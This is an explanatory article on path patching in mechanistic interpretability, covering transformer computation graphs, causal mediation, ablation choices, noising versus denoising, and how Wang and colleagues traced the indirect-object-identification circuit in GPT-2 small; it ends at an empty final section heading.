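# Path patching for finding circuits in transformers, and the risk of pruning too much by hand

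## What are a circuit, an edge and a patch?

Path patching is an experimental technique for measuring how much one connection between two parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, contributes to a chosen behaviour. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Researchers repeat the measurement over many connections, keep those with a large effect and discard the rest. The connections they keep form a circuit, a small part of the network that they consider responsible for the behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique under this name in *Interpretability in the Wild* and applied it by hand to GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Discarding too many connections produces a circuit that misdescribes the model, sometimes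 without any visible loss of performance.

### A transformer drawn as a graph

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next in a text. Wang and colleagues worked with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This one has 14 tokens, and the sensible next token is "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so the task of predicting "Mary" is called indirect object identification.

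The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. This vector is the token's embedding. From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer changes the stream in two steps. Twelve attention heads each compute a vector, and the model adds all twelve to the stream. Then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network) computes one more vector from the updated stream, and the model adds that too. Nothing in the stream gets overwritten. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after any layer as a sum, which for the last layer of GPT-2 small comes to

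$$h_{12} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ the combined output of the heads in layer $k$. A final matrix converts the last vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function (the softmax) turns them into probabilities. The matrix is linear, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can split any logit into separate contributions from the embedding, from each head and from each MLP.

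An MLP works on one position at a time, so only the heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value at that position. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. For example, if a head's query at the final "to" matches the key at "Mary", the head moves information about Mary to the final "to", where the model predicts the next word.

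The running sum also explains why the graph of a transformer is so dense. A head in the ninth layer takes as its input the stream after the eighth, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. An edge is one component's output considered as a term in another component's input, and a researcher can replace that term while leaving the others alone. The network has no separate connection for each edge, and the two components need not be in neighbouring layers. For example, a head in the first layer has a direct edge to the logits. Heads in the same layer have no edges between them because they all receive the same stream, but the MLP of that layer comes after them and receives their outputs.

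Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component uses it. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so the terms are not perfectly independent. Barez and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues both treat the factor as fixed for a given input, so the sum still holds approximately.

### How many edges there are

An attention head uses its input three times, for the query, the key and the value, so researchers commonly draw three edges into it from each earlier component. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calculates the total number of edges in GPT-2 small this way.

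| Where the edges run | How the number comes about | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| From a head to a head in a later layer | 66 pairs of layers × 12 × 12 heads × 3 inputs | 28,512 |
| From the embedding to heads | 144 heads × 3 inputs | 432 |
| From an MLP to heads in later layers | 66 pairs of layers × 12 heads × 3 inputs | 2,376 |
| From a head to an MLP in the same or a later layer | 78 pairs × 12 heads | 936 |
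| Among the embedding and the MLPs | 13 × 12 / 2 | 78 |
| Into the logits | 144 heads + 12 MLPs + the embedding | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) uses this drawing, with 158 nodes. Other papers draw the same model differently. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) includes only the heads, which gives 28,512 candidate edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) has 156 nodes and 10,296 edges, which is the count if each head and MLP is joined once, instead of three times, to every head in a later layer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) repeats each component at every token position, which raises the average edge count for one form of the indirect-object sentences to about 593,000. For Llama-3-8B, a larger model, it is about 25.7 million.

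A percentage of edges therefore means little unless you know how the graph was drawn. A circuit of 500 edges is 1.5% of a graph with 32,491 edges and almost 5% of one with 10,296.

A path is a chain of one or more edges. Ferrando and colleagues multiply out the simplest case, two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and get four paths from the embedding to the logits: one direct, one through each head, and one through both heads in turn. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. If we count only the attention heads in GPT-2 small, with a single edge between any two, a path can skip each of the 12 layers or pass through one of its 12 heads, which makes $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. That is too many to test one by one, so researchers search for circuits edge by edge.

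### Two prompts and one number

To find out which components matter for choosing "Mary", a researcher needs a second prompt that resembles the first but lacks the information that determines the answer. The original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues corrupt a sentence by replacing its names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name appears twice, so the prompt no longer indicates who receives the drink.

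The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, although its average probability was only 49%, with the rest going to other continuations. Subtracting the logits cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a component that makes names in general more likely. This helps when studying how the model chooses between the two names, but it also means the measure misses any part of the computation that makes the model predict a name at all.

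Activation patching uses both prompts in three runs, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe in *Unboxing the Black Box*. In the clean run, the researcher stores the output of every component. In the corrupted run, the model processes the altered sentence and its answer gets worse. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that the researcher replaces one component's output with the stored clean value and lets everything downstream recompute. If the logit difference rises back towards its clean level, that component carried information the answer depends on.

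A patch can also place a corrupted value into a clean run, where a drop in the logit difference indicates that the replaced value matters. The two directions can disagree. For example, if two heads both supply the name and either is enough, restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing because the other still supplies the name.

In either direction, activation patching puts the replaced output into the residual stream, where every later component receives it, so the method doesn't isolate the route by which the change has its effect. Path patching passes the replacement only along chosen edges.

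### Where the idea comes from

The logic comes from causal mediation analysis in statistics. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first published in 2001, discusses a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own influence on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. To isolate the direct effect one would give the drug but hold each patient's aspirin at the amount he would have taken without it. To isolate the indirect effect one would withhold the drug and give him the aspirin he would have taken with it. Write $x$ for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment, $Y$ for recovery, and $Z_x$ for the aspirin a patient takes under $x$. The average effects are

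$$\text{direct} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}], \qquad \text{indirect} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

These quantities are hard to measure in patients, because one would have to observe the same person both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a network can be run under both conditions. They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of a single neuron or attention head, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that component to the value it takes under "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. This is activation patching, with the component in the role of the aspirin.

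Wang and colleagues present path patching as a generalisation of this work. But Pearl had already defined the effect of a treatment along a selected set of paths, while the remaining paths behave as they would have without the treatment.

His paper also gives an example in which measuring parts one at a time misses the effect entirely. A patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The direct effect is zero, because holding aspirin at its untreated level means giving none. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the treatment cures the patient. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects in their gender-bias data added up to roughly the total, which surprised them because the system is so non-linear. Interactions of this kind therefore need not be large, but the definitions don't rule out large ones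 in other tasks.

### Switching parts off

Ablation means disabling a component, and the difficulty is choosing what to replace its output with. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments.

Wang and colleagues prefer mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters. For example, if a head's output signals that a name has occurred twice, averaging over sentences of the Mary-and-John type would preserve that signal, because they all repeat a name. They therefore average over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence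 template so that a given position always has the same grammatical role.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the one it had on another prompt. The advantage is that the component really produces this value, whereas an average may not match its output on any input. Activation patching is resample ablation of a single component when it puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Li and Janson have since proposed optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

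### What a good circuit has to satisfy

The word "circuit" came into use through work on image models around 2020, where the nodes were features, which are meaningful directions in a network's internal space. Wang and colleagues used whole components as nodes instead. They define a circuit $C$ as a subgraph of the full model $M$ that is responsible for some behaviour. Running the circuit means ablating every node outside it, or every other edge if the circuit consists of selected edges. $F(C)$ is the resulting average logit difference, and $F(M)$ is the average for the intact model. They then set three conditions.

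Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Completeness requires the two to keep agreeing when one damages both in the same way: for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ ablated as well". Minimality requires every node to earn its place. For each node $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes such that

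$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

Their toy example shows why faithfulness is not enough. A model contains two identical, parallel chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and answers correctly if either works. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ measures $F(C_1) = 3 = F(M)$, a perfect score. Removing $K = C_1$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3. This gap of 3 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

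The same example shows why the minimality condition needs the set $K$. In the full circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$, removing one node from $C_1$ doesn't lower performance, because $C_2$ compensates, so the node looks superfluous. Once $C_2$ is ablated as the set $K$, removing the same node lowers performance by 3.

Testing faithfulness takes a single comparison, but testing completeness takes one for every subset of the circuit's nodes. A circuit of 20 nodes has more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers can only sample them. If they find a high completeness gap, they know the circuit is missing something, but low gaps on the sampled subsets are only weak evidence that it is complete.

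Usage has changed since 2022. Many papers now report faithfulness as a normalised score, $(m - b')/(b - b')$ in the notation of *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, where $m$ is the circuit's performance and $b$ and $b'$ are the model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's clean performance. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of a behaviour that the identified parts account for, and they recommend evaluating circuits partly by how much of the behaviour they recover. By that measure $C_1$ alone would count as complete, although it gets the worst possible result on the 2022 test.

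## How does path patching measure one connection?

To measure one connection, Wang and colleagues run the model four times. The connection goes from what they call the sender, the component whose output they change, to the receiver, which takes in that change. In their experiments the sender is always an attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

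### Four runs of the model

Suppose you want to know how much head 7.9 contributes to the query of head 9.9 at the final "to". (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt uses the names Alice, Peter and Susan instead.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every head.
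2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give head 7.9 its output from the corrupted run and hold every other head at its clean output. The MLPs and layer normalisations compute as usual. Record the query that head 9.9 would form from this altered stream, but keep the head's output at its clean value.
4. Run the clean prompt one last time and change only the query of head 9.9, which takes the recorded value. Everything after it computes as usual. The effect of the connection is the difference between this logit difference and the original one.

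The freezing in the third run isolates the connection from head 7.9 to head 9.9. Without it, the changed output of 7.9 would also reach head 8.6 and change what 8.6 passes to 9.9. The recorded query would then combine the direct influence of 7.9 with its influence through 8.6. In Pearl's drug trial, the third run corresponds to finding out how much aspirin a patient would take if treated, and the fourth to giving him that amount without the drug.

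The fourth run is needed to test whether the changed query alters what head 9.9 attends to and, through that, the answer. An edge's score therefore depends on everything downstream of the receiver as well as on the two components the edge connects. If a receiver has no influence on the answer, all its incoming edges score about zero, however much the senders change its input. When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the third run already produces the logits, so the fourth is unnecessary.

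Wang and colleagues average the result over more than 200 prompt pairs. A single pair can be misleading. For example, Nanda found in *Attribution Patching* that a constant in GPT-2 small's final normalisation favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the total logit difference. This bias cancels out if the researcher also includes prompts with the two names swapped.

### Why a "direct" effect can pass through an MLP

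The third run freezes the heads but lets the MLPs respond to the change. Ferrando and colleagues write out what this means for a model with a single layer:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{Attn}\,W_U + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Attn} + x)\,W_U + x\,W_U$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention output at the last position, $x$ is the residual stream before it and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The attention output appears twice because it reaches the logits both directly and through the MLP. Replacing only the first copy measures the direct edge, and replacing only the second measures the route through the MLP. Wang and colleagues replace both copies at once, so what they call the direct effect of a head includes the route through the MLP and excludes only routes through other heads.

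Freezing the other attention heads but recomputing the MLPs suits the search for a circuit made only of attention heads. An MLP processes each token position separately, so it can be treated as part of the path between two heads. Freezing the MLPs too would leave out any influence that passes through them, because no node in the circuit could account for it.

But leaving the MLPs unfrozen makes the measurement coarser. The MLPs of layers 7 and 8 lie between heads 7.9 and 9.9, so the score covers four routes: one direct, one through each MLP and one through both. From a head in the first layer to the logits there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ such routes. The score doesn't show which of them matter, and the MLPs do contribute to this task. Wang and colleagues could disable any single MLP except the first and the model still performed well, but when they disabled all the MLPs after the first, it could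 no longer do the task. A researcher who treats MLPs as nodes has to freeze them in the third run as well, and will get a different score for the same pair of heads.

Even a carefully isolated patch also affects the layer normalisations, which slightly changes how the receiver processes all the other terms in the stream.

### Queries, keys and values

A sender can influence a head through its query or key, which changes where the head attends, or through its value, which changes what the head moves. Wang and colleagues patch these inputs separately. They found that heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the logit difference through both the keys and the values of the same group of later heads, but with opposite signs. Patching all the inputs together would have partly cancelled these effects and made the connections look weaker than they are.

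This separation also lets the researcher work out which position to patch. For a head that moves information from the second "John" to the final "to", the researcher tests possible influences on the query at "to" and on the key and value at the second "John".

Path patching also suggests what a connection does. Wang and colleagues corrupted the input from four earlier heads to the queries of the heads that copy out the answer. The copying heads then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the four earlier heads evidently help direct attention away from the wrong name.

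### Direct and indirect effects in a toy model

In an example model with two heads, head A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Head B outputs half of what it receives from A. The logit difference is $2A + 2B$, which is $2 + 1 = 3$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

Ordinary activation patching sets A to 0 everywhere. B then drops to 0, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 0. To patch only the path from A to the output, the researcher sets A to 0 but holds B at its clean value of 0.5. The logit difference falls to 1, so this path contributes 2. To patch only the path from A to B, the researcher gives B the corrupted A but gives the output the clean one. B then outputs 0 and the logit difference falls to 2, so this path contributes 1. The direct effect of 2 and the indirect effect of 1 add up to the total of 3.

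Activation patching of A alone could not have produced this breakdown. If the logit difference were $6B$, with no direct path from A to the output, corrupting A would still lower it by 3. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this second arrangement mediation, because A acts only through B, and contrasts it with amplification, where A acts directly and B takes A as input and boosts or dampens its effect. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes the two models, since it lowers the logit difference by 2 in the first and leaves it unchanged in the second.

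The parts add up here only because the formula is a plain sum. Write $f(a, b)$ for the logit difference when the output receives $a$ from A and $b$ from B. Then

$$\text{direct} + \text{indirect} - \text{total} = f(1, \tfrac12) - f(0, \tfrac12) - f(1, 0) + f(0, 0)$$

The right-hand side is zero if A and B contribute independently. Suppose instead that the logit difference is the product $6AB$, which is again 3 on the clean prompt. Corrupting either path reduces it to 0, so each path has an effect of 3, and the two effects sum to 6, twice the total. If the logit difference is instead the larger of $3A$ and $6B$, corrupting either path alone leaves it at 3 because the other path still supplies the full amount, so the two individual effects sum to 0.

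Real transformers contain many such interactions. An attention weight depends on the product of a query and a key, and the head then multiplies that weight by a value. MLPs apply a non-linear function to their input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured the discrepancy for whole MLPs in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, on prompts that ask for a fact. They restored neighbouring MLPs in groups of 3, 5 and 10 and compared the largest effect with the sum of the effects from restoring each MLP alone. The joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, respectively. These figures measure effects on probability, which is non-linear, but the gap was typically at least 20% in their other settings too.

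Edge scores therefore can't be added to find the combined effect of removing several edges. If a researcher discards a hundred edges that each score 0.01, the total loss may be much more or much less than 1.

### What a score shows

A large drop in the logit difference shows that the connection carries information that differs between the two prompts, and that the rest of the model uses this information on the clean prompt, but not what the information is. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of language models trained on different languages, calls path patching the most standard technique in the field but says that on its own it only identifies important heads, so the paper also uses other analyses. Wang and colleagues also looked at where each head attends and ran further experiments before they assigned it a function.

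A small effect is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. The sender may have no relevant information, or the receiver may not use it. Another component may supply the same information, as in the model that takes the larger of two values. Or the sender may do something important that is the same on both prompts. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) give what looks like an example in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They prompted GPT-2 small with "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen, and the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced head 5.6's output with its output on a noisy version of the prompt, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they instead used its output on the same sentence with a different number, the rate was 88.0%. They suspect that the head recognises that a number is present. Both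 sentences contain a number, so swapping the head's outputs between them can't reveal this.

Opposite effects can also cancel. Suppose an edge raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, although it matters on every prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend measures that prevent effects from canceling across prompts. They also warn that a group of paths can look unimportant because the effects of its members offset one another.

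If the logit difference rises when the researcher corrupts a connection, the connection works against the right answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 clearly do this through their direct paths to the logits, and Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it might be wrong. Removing such a connection changes the model's behaviour, just as removing a helpful one does.

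For an edge between two heads, a negative effect can come from the receiver rather than the sender. If the logit difference in the toy model were $2A - 2B$, it would be 1 on the clean prompt, and corrupting the path from A to B would raise it to 2. Along this path, A only passes its signal to B, and B's output lowers the logit difference.

### Into a clean run or into a corrupted one

The four-run procedure inserts a corrupted value into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and treat it as a test of whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising instead inserts a clean value into a corrupted run, which tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Swapping the two prompts turns path patching into denoising. The two directions can give different results, as the three toy models show.

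| Logit difference | Loss when A → output is corrupted | Loss when A → B is corrupted | Gain when A → output is restored | Gain when A → B is restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2A + 2B$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $6AB$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of $3A$ and $6B$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When both inputs are necessary, noising finds both connections. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one input still leaves the other corrupted. When either input is enough, denoising finds both connections and noising finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases AND gates and OR gates. They suggest that an AND arises when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR when backup heads can do the same job.

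Nanda considers showing that a component is sufficient much stronger evidence than showing that it matters. This is reasonable for a positive result, since few components can restore the right answer on their own. But someone pruning a circuit acts on negative results, which are unreliable with either method. Noising alone would lead them to discard interchangeable connections, and denoising alone would lead them to discard connections that work only in combination. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes denoising and concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This conclusion would be wrong in the $6AB$ model, where restoring B's output in the corrupted run leaves the logit difference at 0 even though the answer depends on information from B.

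Discarding an edge that scores near zero in both directions is safer, but it can still be a mistake. Suppose a model answers correctly if at least two of three heads supply the name. Corrupting one head in a clean run leaves two, and restoring one in a corrupted run gives only one, so neither change affects the answer and each head looks useless in both tests.

Denoising a late component can also succeed completely while revealing almost nothing about the earlier connections that made it work. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back the whole answer because that output already contains the result of everything that came before it. Restoring the head's output has no effect because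 "Peace" is still corrupted.

It is less clear how often the two directions disagree in real models. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising when they compared methods, and left the contrast with noising to future work.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Path patching can only detect connections that carry a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda go through the options for the second prompt when the first is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

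| Names in the corrupted prompt | What a patch can then detect |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Which names the model has read |
| John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every component relevant to the task |

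Wang and colleagues used the last kind throughout. It is the most likely to reveal a connection, but a large effect could then come from a name's identity, its position or its repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit.

The choice of altered prompt can determine which components a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads in GPT-2 small and looked for the three main heads that copy the name to the output. When they replaced only the second occurrence of the subject with the other name, they detected one of the three. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

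Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, so they don't have to write a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda found that this disturbs the model in ways that real sentences don't. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads give the right name an average of 58% of their attention. With noise, the two names got 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the four heads that normally steer this attention. This recovered all of the clean logit difference in runs corrupted with real names, but only 49% in the noisy runs. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it helps on ordinary sentences. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens with similar ones wherever possible.

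Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that path patching supports no claims about prompts unlike those the researcher tested, since a path can be inactive on one set of sentences and important on another.

### Choosing the measure

Both papers Nanda co-wrote recommend the logit difference. The logits are nearly linear in the residual stream, so a head that adds 1 to the logit difference adds about 1 regardless of what the rest of the model contributes. The effect on a probability, however, depends on its starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

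Measuring probability can also miss connections that work against the answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original correct name had a probability of only 0.0005 in the corrupted run. Restoring a head that suppresses this name can't lower its probability by more than that, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 were detectable only with the logit difference. This problem comes from denoising. On the clean prompt, the correct name's probability has plenty of room to rise or fall.

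The logit difference can also mislead. If the corrupted prompt has its own right answer, the model starts with a much higher logit for that answer. A patch that simply damages the model shrinks this gap, so the logit difference rises as though the patch had restored something. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two names separately.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. It is never negative, so opposite effects on different prompts can't cancel in the average, but it also registers changes unrelated to the choice between Mary and John. When the task is only this choice, the logit difference seems the better measure, provided the researcher also looks at the individual prompts, which takes no additional runs.

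### What it costs to test every connection

The first two runs serve all connections. The third depends only on the sender: since every other head stays frozen, a single run can record the altered inputs of all possible receivers at once. Only the fourth run has to be repeated for each sender and receiver. With $S$ senders and $E$ edges between heads, one prompt pair therefore takes

$$2 + S + E$$

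forward passes. For GPT-2 small, with its 144 heads and 28,512 edges between them, that makes 28,658 passes. This includes the direct paths from heads to the logits, because the third run measures those. With 200 prompt pairs the total is about 5.7 million, although a computer can process many prompts in parallel. Testing each token position separately in a sentence of 14 tokens raises the number for one pair to about 400,000.

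The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, which gives 2,115,000 edges between heads, 74 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each pass takes longer. Nanda considers it impractical to run one pass per patch for every pair of heads, and proposes a gradient approximation that estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

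Wang and colleagues avoided most of this computation by not testing every pair. They chose a group of receivers, such as the queries of the name-copying heads, and patched one sender at a time into the whole group. This sweep takes at most $2 + 2 \times 144 = 290$ passes per prompt pair. Each score measures the combined effect of several edges, so a sender can score highly even if it affects only one head in the group.

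## How is a whole circuit traced by hand?

To trace a circuit by hand, a researcher starts at the output and works backwards. The researcher first takes the logits as the receiver and patches every head into them, one at a time. The next step is to pick out the heads with large effects, work out what they do, and make one of their inputs the next receiver. The trace ends when the newly found heads respond to the tokens themselves. Each result determines what to test next, so an early decision about what to follow affects everything found later.

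### Choosing a task

Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification largely because they expected to be able to explain it. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, they call this "streetlight interpretability" and say that the task is probably unrepresentative of how hard language models are to interpret in general.

They generated their prompts from 15 templates, each with the two names in either order, and filled them with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Every name is a single token, so the positions line up across prompts. They report effects averaged over all these prompts, but the logit difference varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about 40%. They think the model probably uses a slightly different circuit for each template, and the one they found may just be the most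 active. A head that matters for only one template could easily have too small an average effect to be noticed.

The team also made an early mistake that nearly hid part of the circuit. They switched heads off using averages over indirect-object prompts, which preserve the signal that a name has been repeated, so the heads that detect the repetition seemed to have little effect. Pruning on that basis would have removed the beginning of the circuit.

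### From the logits back to the first layers

The table shows the sweeps for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Receiver | Position of the receiver | Heads that stood out | Name of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | final "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name Mover Heads |
| Logits | final "to" | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative Name Mover Heads |
| Queries of the Name Mover Heads | final "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-Inhibition Heads |
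| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate Token Heads |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | second "John" | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction Heads |
| Keys of the S-Inhibition Heads | second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | "Fuzzy" versions of the two groups above |
| Keys of the Induction Heads | "went" | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous Token Heads |

The first sweep shows that the Name Mover Heads raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", but not how. They may copy the name, since they attend mostly to "Mary" from the final "to". To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. For each of the three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They call this percentage the copy score. The Negative Name Mover Heads instead lower the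 logit of whatever name they attend to.

The team next had to choose which input of the Name Mover Heads to follow. These heads copy the name they attend to, so the team needed to find out why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". That depends on the query at the final "to" and on the keys at the two names. The team followed the query because they thought the keys came too early in the sentence to contain much information about the task. This makes sense, since nothing at the first "John" can indicate that John will be mentioned again. But the keys may still carry something the task needs, such as the fact that the token is a name, and following only the query leaves the components that supply it out of the circuit.

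Four heads had a clear effect on the queries. The patching experiment described earlier showed that they steer the Name Mover Heads away from the first "John". The four heads put 51% of their attention on the second "John" on average. They could be passing on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To separate these signals, the team wrote sentences in which the position signal was correct or reversed and the name signal was correct, random or reversed. They then replaced the outputs of all four heads with those from the new sentences and let the rest of the model recompute. The logit difference changed as follows.

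| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These results are close to the sum of two separate effects,

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is random. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". Adding words at the start of the sentence, without changing the distance between the two occurrences of "John", had practically no effect. The position signal therefore probably encodes that distance.

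The S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so something must already have placed this information at the second "John", where the heads read it as part of their values. Patching supported this, since patching the values had the largest effect and patching the queries had no significant effect. The team therefore concentrated on the values and moved the analysis of the keys to an appendix.

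Four heads affected the values, and the team sorted them by attention pattern. From the second "John", two attend to the first "John" and two attend to the word after it, "went". Earlier research had found the second pattern in Induction Heads, which complete repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, these heads attend to that B at the next A. To test whether the four heads behave this way in general, the team gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after it.

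Another experiment linked these four heads to the position signal. Replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop the team got by doing the same to the S-Inhibition Heads. The figure was less than 8% when the replacement sentences changed the repeated name but not its position. The name signal presumably arrives some other way, perhaps directly from the embedding of the second "John".

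The evidence for the three heads found through the keys is weaker. Head 5.8 gives "went" less than 10% of its attention, and head 5.9 also attends to tokens before the name. Head 0.10 failed the random-token test, although it does attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name in ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues included all three anyway. A stricter researcher could have left them out and reported a circuit of 23 heads instead of 26.

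For the last sweep, the team used what was already known about Induction Heads. An earlier head, the Previous Token Head, writes at "went" that the token before it was "John". The Induction Head at the second "John" then attends to "went" because its query matches the key there. So the team patched into the Induction Heads' keys at "went" and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, the same two that attended most to the previous token in the random sequences. The team found nothing significant when it patched into the Induction Heads' queries.

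Knowing the mechanism in advance made this step quick, but it also led the team to look mainly where they expected to find something. The Induction Heads supply a position, whereas earlier research described them as copying the next word, and the team did not investigate how they do this. They also skipped some checks for lack of time, such as testing whether the weights of the Duplicate Token Heads compare one token with another.

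The trace ended with these heads. Head 4.11 still has incoming edges from 48 earlier heads, but stopping there was reasonable because attending to the previous token only requires positional information, which the embedding already contains.

### What the finished circuit does

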